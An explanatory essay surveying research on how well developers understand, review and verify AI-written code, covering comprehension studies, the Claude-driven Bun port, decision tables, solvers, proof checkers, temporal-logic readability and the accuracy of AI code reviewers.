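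Participants also took longer to find each mutation if they had left more of the work to the AI, either by taking more of their finished code directly from the chat or by copying more of the task description into their prompts instead of writing their own. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

### When an agent edits the code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested people who had used an agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of tic-tac-toe, played on a five-by-five board with each player placing two symbols per turn. Some students used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only a few lines of general help at a time, so they had to write the program themselves.

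The agent users could see each edit as a diff, accept or reject it, and read a summary of the agent's work. They finished the game faster and more accurately than the chatbot users. Both groups then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets that appeared in the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
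| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would be right half the time on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. They were also clearly worse at explaining what parts of it were for.

The last question most resembles a reviewer's job, and the groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding the code. Each change had one fairly direct consequence. In one, the program looked for the status message under a name that no longer existed, so the message stopped updating. This is the simplest kind of second-order effect, with no other conditions to consider. The result is still evidence against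 the idea that using an agent weakens every kind of understanding.

Next, all the students had to add features to their games with only the chatbot to help them. The two groups did about equally well. The agent users started with better code but understood it less, and in the researchers' statistical model these two effects almost cancelled out.

Agent users who reviewed the edits more carefully did better on the questions. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes automatically by sending another prompt. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on a web programming quiz before the experiment (71% against 60%), so some of the difference may come from skill. An analysis that adjusted for quiz scores also favored the careful reviewers, but the groups were so small that this is only weak evidence. The careful reviewers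 still averaged less than the chatbot users, so reviewing every file may not teach people as much as writing the code.

Some students saw no need to review the changes because they could watch the game working. One student rarely reviewed them, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". A working dashboard would give the same reassurance to someone reviewing the change to "admin".

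### Comprehension debt

Alakmeh and colleagues use the term comprehension debt for the gap between the code that developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. The word "debt" suggests that the time developers save now will be lost later, when they need to correct or extend the code. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants lost only 30 seconds of the ten minutes they had saved, but they also missed some faults. Findings from other studies on the size of the debt are mixed.

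In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that developers learned substantially less about an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code for other programs to use) when they had an AI assistant. They gave 52 developers two tasks that required the library, and half could ask the assistant for help. All then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

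The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read code during the tasks, but the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, thought the debugging result might be particularly concerning. Reviewers need debugging skills to recognise when code is wrong and work out why.

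Scores also varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to rank the methods, but the results suggest that people can let AI write code and still understand it.

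In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found no clear loss of understanding. They asked 15 graduate students to add features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests instead of 4.2. Their average score on questions about the application was 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

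The students in this study always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application from the earlier task. That familiarity should have raised their scores and may have hidden a loss from using Copilot, although tiredness could have lowered them. The clearest finding is that passing more tests was not associated with understanding more. A manager who sees an AI-assisted change pass its tests can't conclude that the person who submitted it could explain it.

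Alakmeh and colleagues used a larger program, an online shop with more than 200 files. They had 21 students add a registration feature, some with ChatGPT and some without, and then a login feature with no outside help. The two groups did not differ greatly in understanding, according to Oertel and colleagues' summary of the results. But Alakmeh and colleagues identified three kinds of developer:

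- Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made the changes themselves.
- "Understanding-gated" developers understood the program and made their own plan, but relied on AI to carry it out.
- "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with AI, understood little, and struggled without it.

An average over all the students hides these differences. However, the researchers derived the three types from the same 21 people whose understanding the types describe, so the types need testing on other developers.

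In several of these studies, people who checked or questioned the code understood it better. Qiao and colleagues, for example, divided students by their scores after using Copilot. The higher-scoring students switched from writing code to looking at it about 11 times each, and the others about twice. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to check more or less. Capable programmers may check more, in which case requiring everyone to review each file would help less than these comparisons suggest.

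### Asking an AI to explain the code

A reviewer who can't follow a change may ask an AI to explain it. White, Rose and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*. They had 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java, each about 30 to 70 lines long. The students could ask Google's Gemini about three of the pieces, and then answered four questions about each of the six without AI. The researchers wrote the code themselves, so the experiment didn't test how well people understand AI-written code.

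While the students worked, a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and they pressed a button when they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. The students reacted 11.2% more slowly overall in the tasks with Gemini, and still 6.9% more slowly during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available.

The extra effort did not improve their understanding. The students averaged 3.22 correct answers out of four with Gemini and 3.23 without it. They did not rate the tasks as significantly harder or easier with Gemini. White and colleagues think that students using the AI had to judge its explanation while also trying to understand the code.

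The questions were too easy to show whether Gemini would help with difficult code, since students got all four right on about half of the pieces. Slower reactions aren't necessarily bad, because they can also mean that someone is thinking more deeply. With only 20 students, the ratings could have missed a modest difference in how hard the tasks felt. The experiment shows that an explanation can take effort to use, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

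About a quarter of the students let the explanations replace the code to some extent. One "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". This is risky for a reviewer because an explanation can be true and still leave out what matters. "This change lets support staff see the dashboard" accurately describes the edit to "admin", but it doesn't mention documents under a legal hold.

### Trust that grows with success

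Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. None of these experiments followed reviewers long enough to show whether they check less as an AI builds a good record, but some results are consistent with this.

Ten of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how participants checked their own code and the AI's, although the AI had saved them ten minutes they could have spent checking. Some of White and colleagues' students said they took Gemini's explanation at face value when the code looked simple. A reviewer who did this might not examine the access program closely, because it has only two short lines.

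*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of how developers work with AI, describes developers who judge AI's work using tests, other reviewers, or a model other than the one that produced it. It warns that they may stop doing this as they become more confident in the AI.

It can be reasonable to check less when an agent's last hundred changes were fine, since reading the next one closely will probably find nothing. But reviewers can't reliably judge from their own experience how many faults get through, because a change with an unnoticed fault looks just like a change without one. The change to "admin", for example, could count as a success for months.

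People do not generally seem to be under the illusion that they understand AI's code as well as their own. All of Oertel and colleagues' interviewees said that they usually understand it less well. The LeadDev survey that Kerner reported also suggests this, since only about a quarter of respondents were very confident about AI-generated changes. But the survey's sponsor sells AI review tools and benefits if engineers worry about such changes. The survey also measured confidence rather than understanding, and "very confident" is a high bar.

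Self-ratings are somewhat informative, since Oertel and colleagues found that people who rated their understanding of a method higher also located its mutations faster. But 18 of the 33 people with usable ratings gave the same score to the method they had written and the one they had produced with AI. A reviewer who knows that AI code is generally harder to understand may still not know which change needs more attention.

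### Half a million lines in 11 days

Even a reviewer who wants to read everything may not have time. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days. Sumner supervised copies of Anthropic's Claude, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

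SmartBear, which sells code review software, studied code review at the technology company Cisco and advised reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at a rate of fewer than 500 lines an hour. The common rule of thumb that a reviewer can read about 400 lines an hour goes back to this study. The figure of 400 was originally a limit on the size of a review, but 400 lines an hour is also within the recommended speed.

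At that speed, 535,000 lines would take about 1,340 hours to read, or 122 hours for each of the 11 days. About 15 people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up. At 500 lines an hour, each day's code would still take 97 hours to read.

Those figures use the length of the old program, and the new one may be longer. *The Rustification of Bun*, an account reposted on a forum, says that Claude generated over a million lines of Rust, at up to about 1,300 lines a minute. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need more than three hours to read one minute of output at that peak rate.

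The rule is only a rough guide for a project like this because it comes from people reviewing code written by other people. A reader can also check a translation against the original, which should be easier than judging new logic. But no plausible reading speed would let one engineer read the whole port in 11 days.

The project had to rely mostly on other checks. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel, and each batch of changes went through two adversarial reviews before it became part of the code. None of the code compiled at first, so Claude then worked through the errors the Rust compiler reported. A compiler can catch mismatches between parts of a program, but it can't check whether support staff should have access to a document.

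Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the port since 17 June. Willison (2026) notes that the program started 10% faster on Linux, "but otherwise, barely anyone noticed". This is good evidence that the port worked in ordinary conditions, because a fault that needed only one or two common conditions would soon have affected many users. It is weaker evidence about faults that need a rare combination of conditions, because people might barely notice those either. For example, they might not notice that support staff can open documents under a legal hold.

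Reviewers can also check a port against the old program, which shows what the new one should do. If the two behave differently, one of them is probably wrong. When an agent builds a new feature, there is often no earlier version to compare it with.

Reviewers can miss more faults when AI writes the code, even if it makes fewer mistakes per change than people, because there is more code to review. Suppose a team used to review 20 changes a week, one in ten of which had a fault, and reviewers found two-thirds of the faults. They would have missed about two faults every three weeks. If an agent now produces 100 changes a week, one in 20 of which has a fault, and reviewers still find two-thirds, they will miss about five every three weeks. To keep finding that share, they would have to read five times as much code.

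### Did reviewers ever understand everything?

A sceptic could reply that reviewers have always worked with incomplete understanding. They mostly read code by other people, so the "unseen" case was common long before AI. Even Ericsson's developers, who knew their system, failed to foresee most of the classes that would change. If teams managed despite this, it isn't obvious why they need to understand AI's code more thoroughly than code written by people.

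Human-written code has an author who knows it well, in addition to any reviewer. Results from Oertel and colleagues give a rough idea of how many more errors could be missed without that author. In their experiment, people missed 11.5% of the mutations in code they had written and 33.1% in code they had never seen. If an author and a reviewer both checked the code and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 11.5% × 33.1%, or about 4%. A reviewer alone would miss 33%, more than eight times as many.

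If the person who produced the code with AI also checked it, that person and the reviewer would together miss 20% × 33.1%, or about 7%, of the faults. The true differences are probably smaller, because a fault one person misses is often hard for the other to see too, and because the authors in the experiment could remember a correct version. Still, the calculation suggests it matters whether the person who asked an agent for a change reads it before passing it to a colleague.

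Another argument for worrying less is that AI code may be more regular than human code, so readers could learn to treat its recurring patterns as chunks. Some students in Balepur and colleagues' study said the agent's comments, clear function names and division of code into parts made it easier to add features. But among students who used the agent, those whose code had fewer comments did better on the questions, so it isn't clear that the comments helped them understand the code.

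None of these experiments directly compared AI-written and human-written code that did the same job. People's impressions are not a reliable substitute for that comparison. One participant in Oertel and colleagues' study said that human code was usually easier to understand and gave the unseen method as an example, but an AI had written that method too.

Tests can find some faults better than reading can, which is the strongest reason to worry less about reading. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study could not run the code while they looked for mutations. In practice, a good test would probably expose a plus that should be a minus within seconds, every time. A team that spent its reviewers' time on writing better tests might well find more faults of this kind.

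If a request to an AI agent mentions only a program's dashboard, tests based on that request will probably check only the dashboard. The reviewer helps most by noticing when a change affects something the tests don't cover. To do that, the reviewer needs to know how the program's parts depend on one another, and people may learn less about this when an agent makes the changes.

### Faults that depend on several conditions

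None of the studies cited here measures how the share of faults reviewers find in AI-written code falls as more conditions interact. Oertel and colleagues altered conditions in some of their mutations, but they did not break down the results by how many conditions had to hold at once to expose a fault. All the mutations were also inside a single method, so nobody had to follow an effect from one file to another.

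Qiao and colleagues came a little closer by asking students what would happen if somebody removed a block of existing code. The students scored 50% on these questions after using Copilot and 57% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the questions did not vary the number of conditions.

In their experiment, Melo and colleagues varied the number of optional features in a program, but they did not compare code written by people with code written by an AI.

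An experiment could test whether people find faults more easily in programs they wrote themselves. Researchers would plant faults that need one to five conditions to occur in programs of similar length. Some participants would have written the program, some would have asked an agent to write it, and some would never have seen it. Any advantage from having written the program might grow with the number of conditions, because the writer may remember why each one is there. It might also shrink, if five interacting conditions are too many even for the person who wrote them.

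## What tables, proofs and AI reviewers can take over

Five interacting conditions may be too many for a person to relate at once, but a table or a computer can do some of that work. Every such aid requires a person to supply some input first, such as a list of conditions or a statement of what the program should do, and still leaves some of the judgment to that person.

### Decision tables

A decision table is a shortened truth table. Its author writes a dash where a condition makes no difference, so that one row can stand for many. This one covers all 32 combinations of the original access rule in seven rows:

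| Row | owner | shared | suspended | hold | admin | access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | true | – | – | no |
| 2 | – | – | – | true | false | no |
| 3 | false | false | – | – | – | no |
| 4 | true | – | false | false | – | **yes** |
| 5 | true | – | false | – | true | **yes** |
| 6 | – | true | false | false | – | **yes** |
| 7 | – | true | false | – | true | **yes** |

Row 1 covers 16 combinations, because a suspended user can't open anything regardless of the other four conditions. Some combinations fit more than one row, which is harmless as long as those rows give the same answer. To find out who can open a document under a hold, a reader looks for "yes" rows that don't require "hold" to be false. These are rows 5 and 7, and both require administrator status.

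A simple program can check a decision table for gaps. If the author forgets row 7, no row covers an administrator who wants to open a held document that somebody else owns and has shared. The same oversight in a line of code would go unnoticed, because the line would return "no" for that case.

The program can also look for contradictions. Two rows contradict each other if their results differ and no condition is true in one and false in the other. If somebody added a row that always gave owners access to their documents, it would contradict rows 1 and 2, and ten of the 32 combinations would have two different results. A person would still have to decide which row was right.

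The table's usefulness depends on which conditions it lists. When a programmer made "admin" true for support staff as well, no entry in this table changed. A table with separate columns for administrators and support staff would have needed two new "yes" rows, which a company lawyer could have spotted. Some rules also can't be condensed into fewer rows. For example, a rule that depends on whether an odd number of ten conditions are true still needs all 1,024 rows.

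Nancy Leveson and her colleagues used a similar layout in the 1990s to specify TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They started with ordinary logical formulas, but long ones were hard to read, especially for aviation experts with no training in logic, so they switched to what they called AND/OR tables. Each column lists values that must all hold, and the condition is true if any column matches. For the access rule, rows 4 to 7 would become the columns.

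This layout needs no brackets and no NOT in front of them, so it avoids some of the forms that developers misread most often in Baron and Feitelson's experiment. But Leveson's team was writing a specification for a real system, not running an experiment, so we can't tell from their experience how much the tables improved understanding.

### Asking a solver for a difference

A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. To compare two versions of a rule, a programmer can give it this formula:

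`old_access XOR new_access`

This is true only when the two versions give different answers. For the change that counted support staff as admins, a solver could reason like this:

1. If the account is suspended, both versions refuse access. So "suspended" must be false.
2. If there is no hold, neither version locks the user out. So "hold" must be true.
3. If the user is an administrator, both versions exempt them. So "administrator" must be false.
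4. If the user is not in support either, both versions lock them out. So "support" must be true.
5. The user must own the document or have it through sharing. The solver tries "owner".

The solver then returns an example: a support worker opening her own document while it is under a legal hold. The old rule denies her access and the new one allows it. The solver finds this case without checking all 64 rows. Real solvers work much the same way, but also guess values, backtrack when a guess fails, and record why it failed so they don't repeat the mistake.

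The reviewer now has one case to consider, and people are better at tracing single cases than at general understanding. If the solver instead proves that no such example exists, the two versions agree on every input. It would prove this for the safer change, which altered only the dashboard's own line. A covering array can't show this unless it includes every combination that matters.

The reviewer still has to decide what the solver should check. If the reviewer asks for any difference in the whole program, the solver might return a case where a support worker looks at the dashboard, which is the change the programmer wanted. Somebody has to think to ask about document access, or list everything that should stay the same.

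In the worst case, each extra condition can double a solver's work, and no known method is fast on every formula. Solvers usually do far better than that, and engineers use them on formulas with many thousands of conditions. But solvers can't finish some much smaller formulas in a reasonable time, including those that describe networks of linked parities. General-purpose solvers also have difficulty with multiplication, so they may have trouble showing that two designs for a multiplication circuit like Dijkstra's always give the same result.

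Large programs are also difficult to turn into formulas. A single number may need 32 or 64 conditions, one for each bit. A loop has to appear in the formula once for every repetition the solver should check. If the result depends on a database, somebody has to describe how the database behaves. Engineers could have used a solver to predict the Cloudflare outage only if they had known to include the query, the file and the limit of 200 features.

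Sometimes a difference between two versions of a program reveals that nobody has decided what the program should do. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the security company Trail of Bits, describes asking three leading AI models to translate a C function that adds one to a number into Python. All three gave the obvious translation. But whole numbers in Python can grow without limit, while in C the result of adding one to the largest allowed number is undefined, so the program might do anything. A solver could find this case, but only the C programmer could say what should happen in it.

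### What a proof checker leaves to the reader

A proof can cover cases that are too numerous or too complicated for a solver to settle by itself. A proof checker, such as Lean, takes a program, a specification and a proof that the program meets the specification, and checks every step of the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, people don't need to read it, however long it is and whoever wrote it. They still have to read the specification and every definition it depends on.

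Suppose the specification for the access program is "only administrators can open a document that is under a hold". If "administrator" means someone with that job, the checker will reject any proof that the version letting in support staff meets the specification. But if the specification uses the program's own definition of "admin", which now includes support staff, that version has a valid proof, which the checker will accept.

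This specification is also incomplete, because a program that never opened any document would satisfy it. Such gaps are easy to leave. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, recommends testing general properties on thousands of random inputs. Its example for a sorting function checks that no item in the result is larger than the next one. A function that always returned an empty list would pass. The test must also check that the result contains the same items as the original list.

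Imperial College London says that a complete specification for a messy application is often longer and harder to write than the program. Most of the Lean projects it mentions have tens of thousands of lines. The largest, Lean's own compiler, has 150,000 to 200,000 lines, well under half the length of the Bun code that Claude translated in 11 days. A proven component also has to exchange data with databases and other software that nobody has proved correct. Proof is therefore easiest to justify for small parts where mistakes are serious, such as an access rule.

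### Can people read specifications?

Proof helps only if the person approving the specification understands it. Several experiments have tested whether people understand specifications written in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to AND, OR and NOT. Engineers use it to specify behaviour that unfolds over time, such as a robot's movements.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people maps for a game of capture the flag, each with a specification that limited what the blue team could do. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

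Participants were biased towards approval. They were right more than half the time when a specification guaranteed a win for blue, but less than half the time when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which would mean they checked a single case to answer a question about all cases. Wrongly approving a specification is also a more dangerous mistake for a reviewer than wrongly rejecting one, because a reviewer's job is to notice what can go wrong.

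Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. An AND/OR table might do better, but preferring a notation is not good evidence of understanding it.

Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques used to specify and verify systems, were very confident either way. Familiarity with these methods correlated modestly with accuracy. The task was new to everyone and little was at stake, so an engineer who has worked with one system for years might do much better. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that called such specifications easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone.

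In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who already had some training. They became interested after a researcher made a mistake in a talk introducing temporal logic, and neither he nor the audience noticed. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
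|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake when writing formulas was leaving out "always". In this logic, "if there is a hold, the document stays closed" applies only to the first moment. To cover every later moment too, the writer has to put "always" at the front. When reading formulas, many people misunderstood "until". The formula for "locked until released" is true only if somebody eventually releases the document, but half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 missed a requirement of this kind.

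If a researcher misread 15% of formulas and the mistakes were independent, the chance of misreading at least one formula in a specification of ten would be about 80%. The real risk is probably lower, since Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble in an earlier round. A rule that doesn't involve time, such as the access rule, should also be easier to read.

Every group did better at reading than at writing, which is somewhat encouraging for people who check specifications drafted by an AI. Siu and colleagues suggest showing examples of permitted behaviour next to the specification, or asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. A solver could supply the examples by finding behaviour that one candidate specification permits and another forbids.

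### How many faults AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer takes a proposed change, usually with access to the rest of the program, and comments on possible faults. It doesn't need a formal specification.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a fault that people later fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these faults before the changes became part of the program, and the rest were found only afterwards. The AI reviewers could search the project and run its code, but nobody told them that the changes contained faults.

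The best reviewer used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its first five comments included the known fault 71.9% of the time. Reviewing a change took about ten minutes and cost about $3 on average. It found 79.6% of the faults that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier, found 47.7% overall, so these figures will soon be out of date.

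Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the faults. They chose the faults so that people had already caught half of them, and the AI found 64.2% of the rest. A project with more careful or less careful human reviewers would get a different total. The test also includes only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

AI reviewers have some of the same difficulties as people. They were less likely to find the fault in larger changes, and their odds of finding it were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two very large private codebases, where only 23% of the faults were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

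The AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of the runs that Yang and colleagues analysed, but identified the fault in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both described the condition's intended behaviour. An AI reviewer can find every use of "admin" in seconds, which is an advantage over a person. But a description such as "let support staff see the dashboard" could still mislead it, and it may have no way to know what the company's lawyers want.

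Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower figures in *CR-Bench-v2*. On 174 changes to Python projects, the best systems found about a third of the known faults. The researchers tested older models than Claude Opus 5 and gave most of them a simpler task, either a single review of the diff or repeated revisions of the model's own review. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

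In the study by Pereira and colleagues, the commercial product Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the faults, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that chose an AI reviewer by reading its comments might therefore choose one that misses most faults.

### False alarms and the people who read them

False alarms are harder to measure, because a comment that is not about the known fault may still be correct about something else. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, but Yang and colleagues did not count how many were wrong.

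Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analysed 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers and found that about 71% were marked as resolved. They also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, where the most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developers had written the code that way on purpose.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports less favourable results. Developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers. The AI suggestions they adopted also increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did. Neither study gives a false-alarm rate, and one can't be worked out from developers' responses, because developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything or reject a correct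 suggestion.

Comments also change how people review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 experienced developers to review small programs containing planted faults. The developers did some reviews alone, some starting from a review by ChatGPT, and some starting from a review that correctly listed every fault and that the researchers presented as the work of an AI.

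With the ChatGPT review, developers found more minor faults but no more serious ones. They kept 89% of its comments and mostly looked at the places it mentioned. ChatGPT has improved a lot since then, so today's version would probably help them find more. But even the perfect review saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A better model may not save time either, as long as people check its work.

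*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found a similar effect in a randomized trial at a company. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written corrections next to their own comments, because they felt responsible for checking the corrections too. The delay disappeared when the company collapsed the corrections for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author.

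### When the same model writes and reviews

Kerner reports that 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those same agents had written. A review helps less if the reviewer misses the same faults as the author, whether they are people or AI agents.

Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers miss many of the same faults. Three leading models found 46.6%, 47.8% and 49.0% of the faults that human reviewers had missed. If the models' misses were independent, at least one model would have found about 86%. When a coordinating agent combined reviews from all three, its first five comments included 52.8% of the faults. Combining three reviews from a single model did just as well, at 53.6%. The coordinating agent may have discarded some correct comments, so the overlap could be smaller than these figures suggest.

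Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that an AI reviewer without a specification checks the code against itself. He planted faults in small Python functions and had AI models review each one five times. Claude caught all five textbook faults, such as a loop that stopped one step early, every time. The models did worse with code that was wrong only under the conventions of a particular profession.

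One function calculated how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry but swapped the times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the error in all five attempts and defended the swapped values as the official rule. Google's Gemini caught it every time, so a model from another company can help. But none of the four models tested caught a violation of a rule about the order of medical diagnosis codes. In an earlier version of one experiment, comments in the code stated the convention, so the reviewer could compare the code with them.

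These experiments are tiny. Zietsman also compared the AI reviewers with automatic tests, which caught every fault, but he had written the tests to target faults he already knew about. The experiments do support his narrower point that a reviewer can't reliably enforce a rule it has never seen. A company's policy on legal holds may be such a rule.

The same problem affects tests. If an agent tests only the dashboard because the request mentioned nothing else, a reviewing agent given the same description has no reason to object. The code, the tests and the review all rely on one reading of the request. The requirement that held documents stay closed has to come from a person, or from a rule written earlier for another purpose.

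### A map of the program

Another approach is to show people how the parts of a program written by a coding agent depend on one another. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which an AI model draws the program as a graph, with up to about eight boxes for its main functions and labelled arrows for how they work together. The model updates the graph as the agent works and highlights the boxes that have changed.

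Sixteen developers used a coding agent to make three changes to the same program, each building on the last. Eight had the graph, and the other eight had only a chat window. Everyone finished all the tasks, then answered questions about the program while they could still look at it.

| Median result | With graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
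| Relationships between parts (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Exact locations in the code (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Time for the second task | 10.3 min | 14.5 min |
| Time for the third task | 9.6 min | 11.9 min |
| Trust in the agent (out of 20) | 17 | 18 |

The graph may have helped people understand relationships but made them worse at knowing where things are. For someone trying to foresee the effects of a change, the gain would matter more than the loss. But each group had only eight people, so all of these differences in understanding and time could be due to chance. In addition, an AI model marked the answers, and no human checked its marking.

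Both groups scored low even though all their programs passed the tests. All eight people with the graph admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. A graph with only eight boxes must also leave a lot out. It might show that staff roles affect document access, but a reader would still need to learn that they do so through an exemption from legal holds.

### Should anyone still read the code?

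People already seem to review code less closely than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes made with AI and 46% for other changes. Some of the drop may be because AI reviewers now make the routine comments first.

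In *Nobody is going to read the code* (May 2026), Loker, who works for the AI code review company CodeRabbit, predicted that most developers would not be looking at code at all within 12 months. By the company's count, logic errors are 75% more common in AI-written changes than in human ones. But he argues that people are bad at finding such errors and can't read changes of 10,000 lines, so they should leave the reading to automated checks and ask only "Did the thing I wanted to happen, happen?"

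Half a year later, his prediction had not come true. In the LeadDev survey, which CodeRabbit sponsored, 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand before it became part of the program, according to Kerner. However, 58% said reviewers understood a change's purpose but not every detail. The dashboard example also shows a weakness in Loker's question, since what the manager wanted did happen.

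In *Software 2.0*, Stannard makes a stronger case from a program whose code he rarely reads. The program breaks computer commands into parts so that an AI assistant can check whether its user has already approved them. A mistake could let the assistant run a command without permission. Stannard tests the program on thousands of commands with known correct results, which takes less than a minute. When it fails in use, he adds the failure to the tests. He believes reading the code as well would add almost nothing.

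He says this works because the program has a narrow job, is easy to verify and gets quick feedback from real use. He thinks most software lacks these advantages and that people should still read most AI-written code. Even in his case, a collection that comes mostly from ordinary commands could miss an unusual one, though a person reading thousands of lines of code that interprets commands could easily miss it too.

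People who expect programmers to stop reading code often compare AI with a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions that few programmers read. Trail of Bits objects that a compiler has to preserve the program's meaning, whereas a language model has to infer what an ambiguous request means and may give a different answer each time.

The main problem is that a model guesses what a request means, not that its output varies. A model that always gave the same answer could still misinterpret the request in the same way every time. Few programs have a complete specification, but if one did, and a checker proved each result against it, varying output would be safe. The comparison with compilers would then be fair, and people could read the specification instead of the code.

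The essay also describes a change to a program its author had written. A user's copy had crashed, and Claude blamed a complicated function, rewrote it and explained the problem convincingly. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the program no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files in the user's data whose names differed only in capital letters, which the user's computer treated as the same file. The author knew the original function was safe because its inputs were limited.

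Existing tests failed after Claude's change, so, as Loker could point out, an automatic check would have stopped it. But the tests did not reveal the real cause. To find it, someone had to understand the program well enough to doubt a plausible explanation and look for another. This is the best argument for keeping people who understand the code, and it applies even if reading every change is a poor way to find faults.

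Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can both write and review code with little supervision only for narrow changes with minor consequences. A team that follows this advice has to recognise such changes. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge what else a change might affect. If one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automatic system puts it into use, 48% said that the person who requested the change should answer for it. In the dashboard example, that person is the manager, who never mentioned documents.
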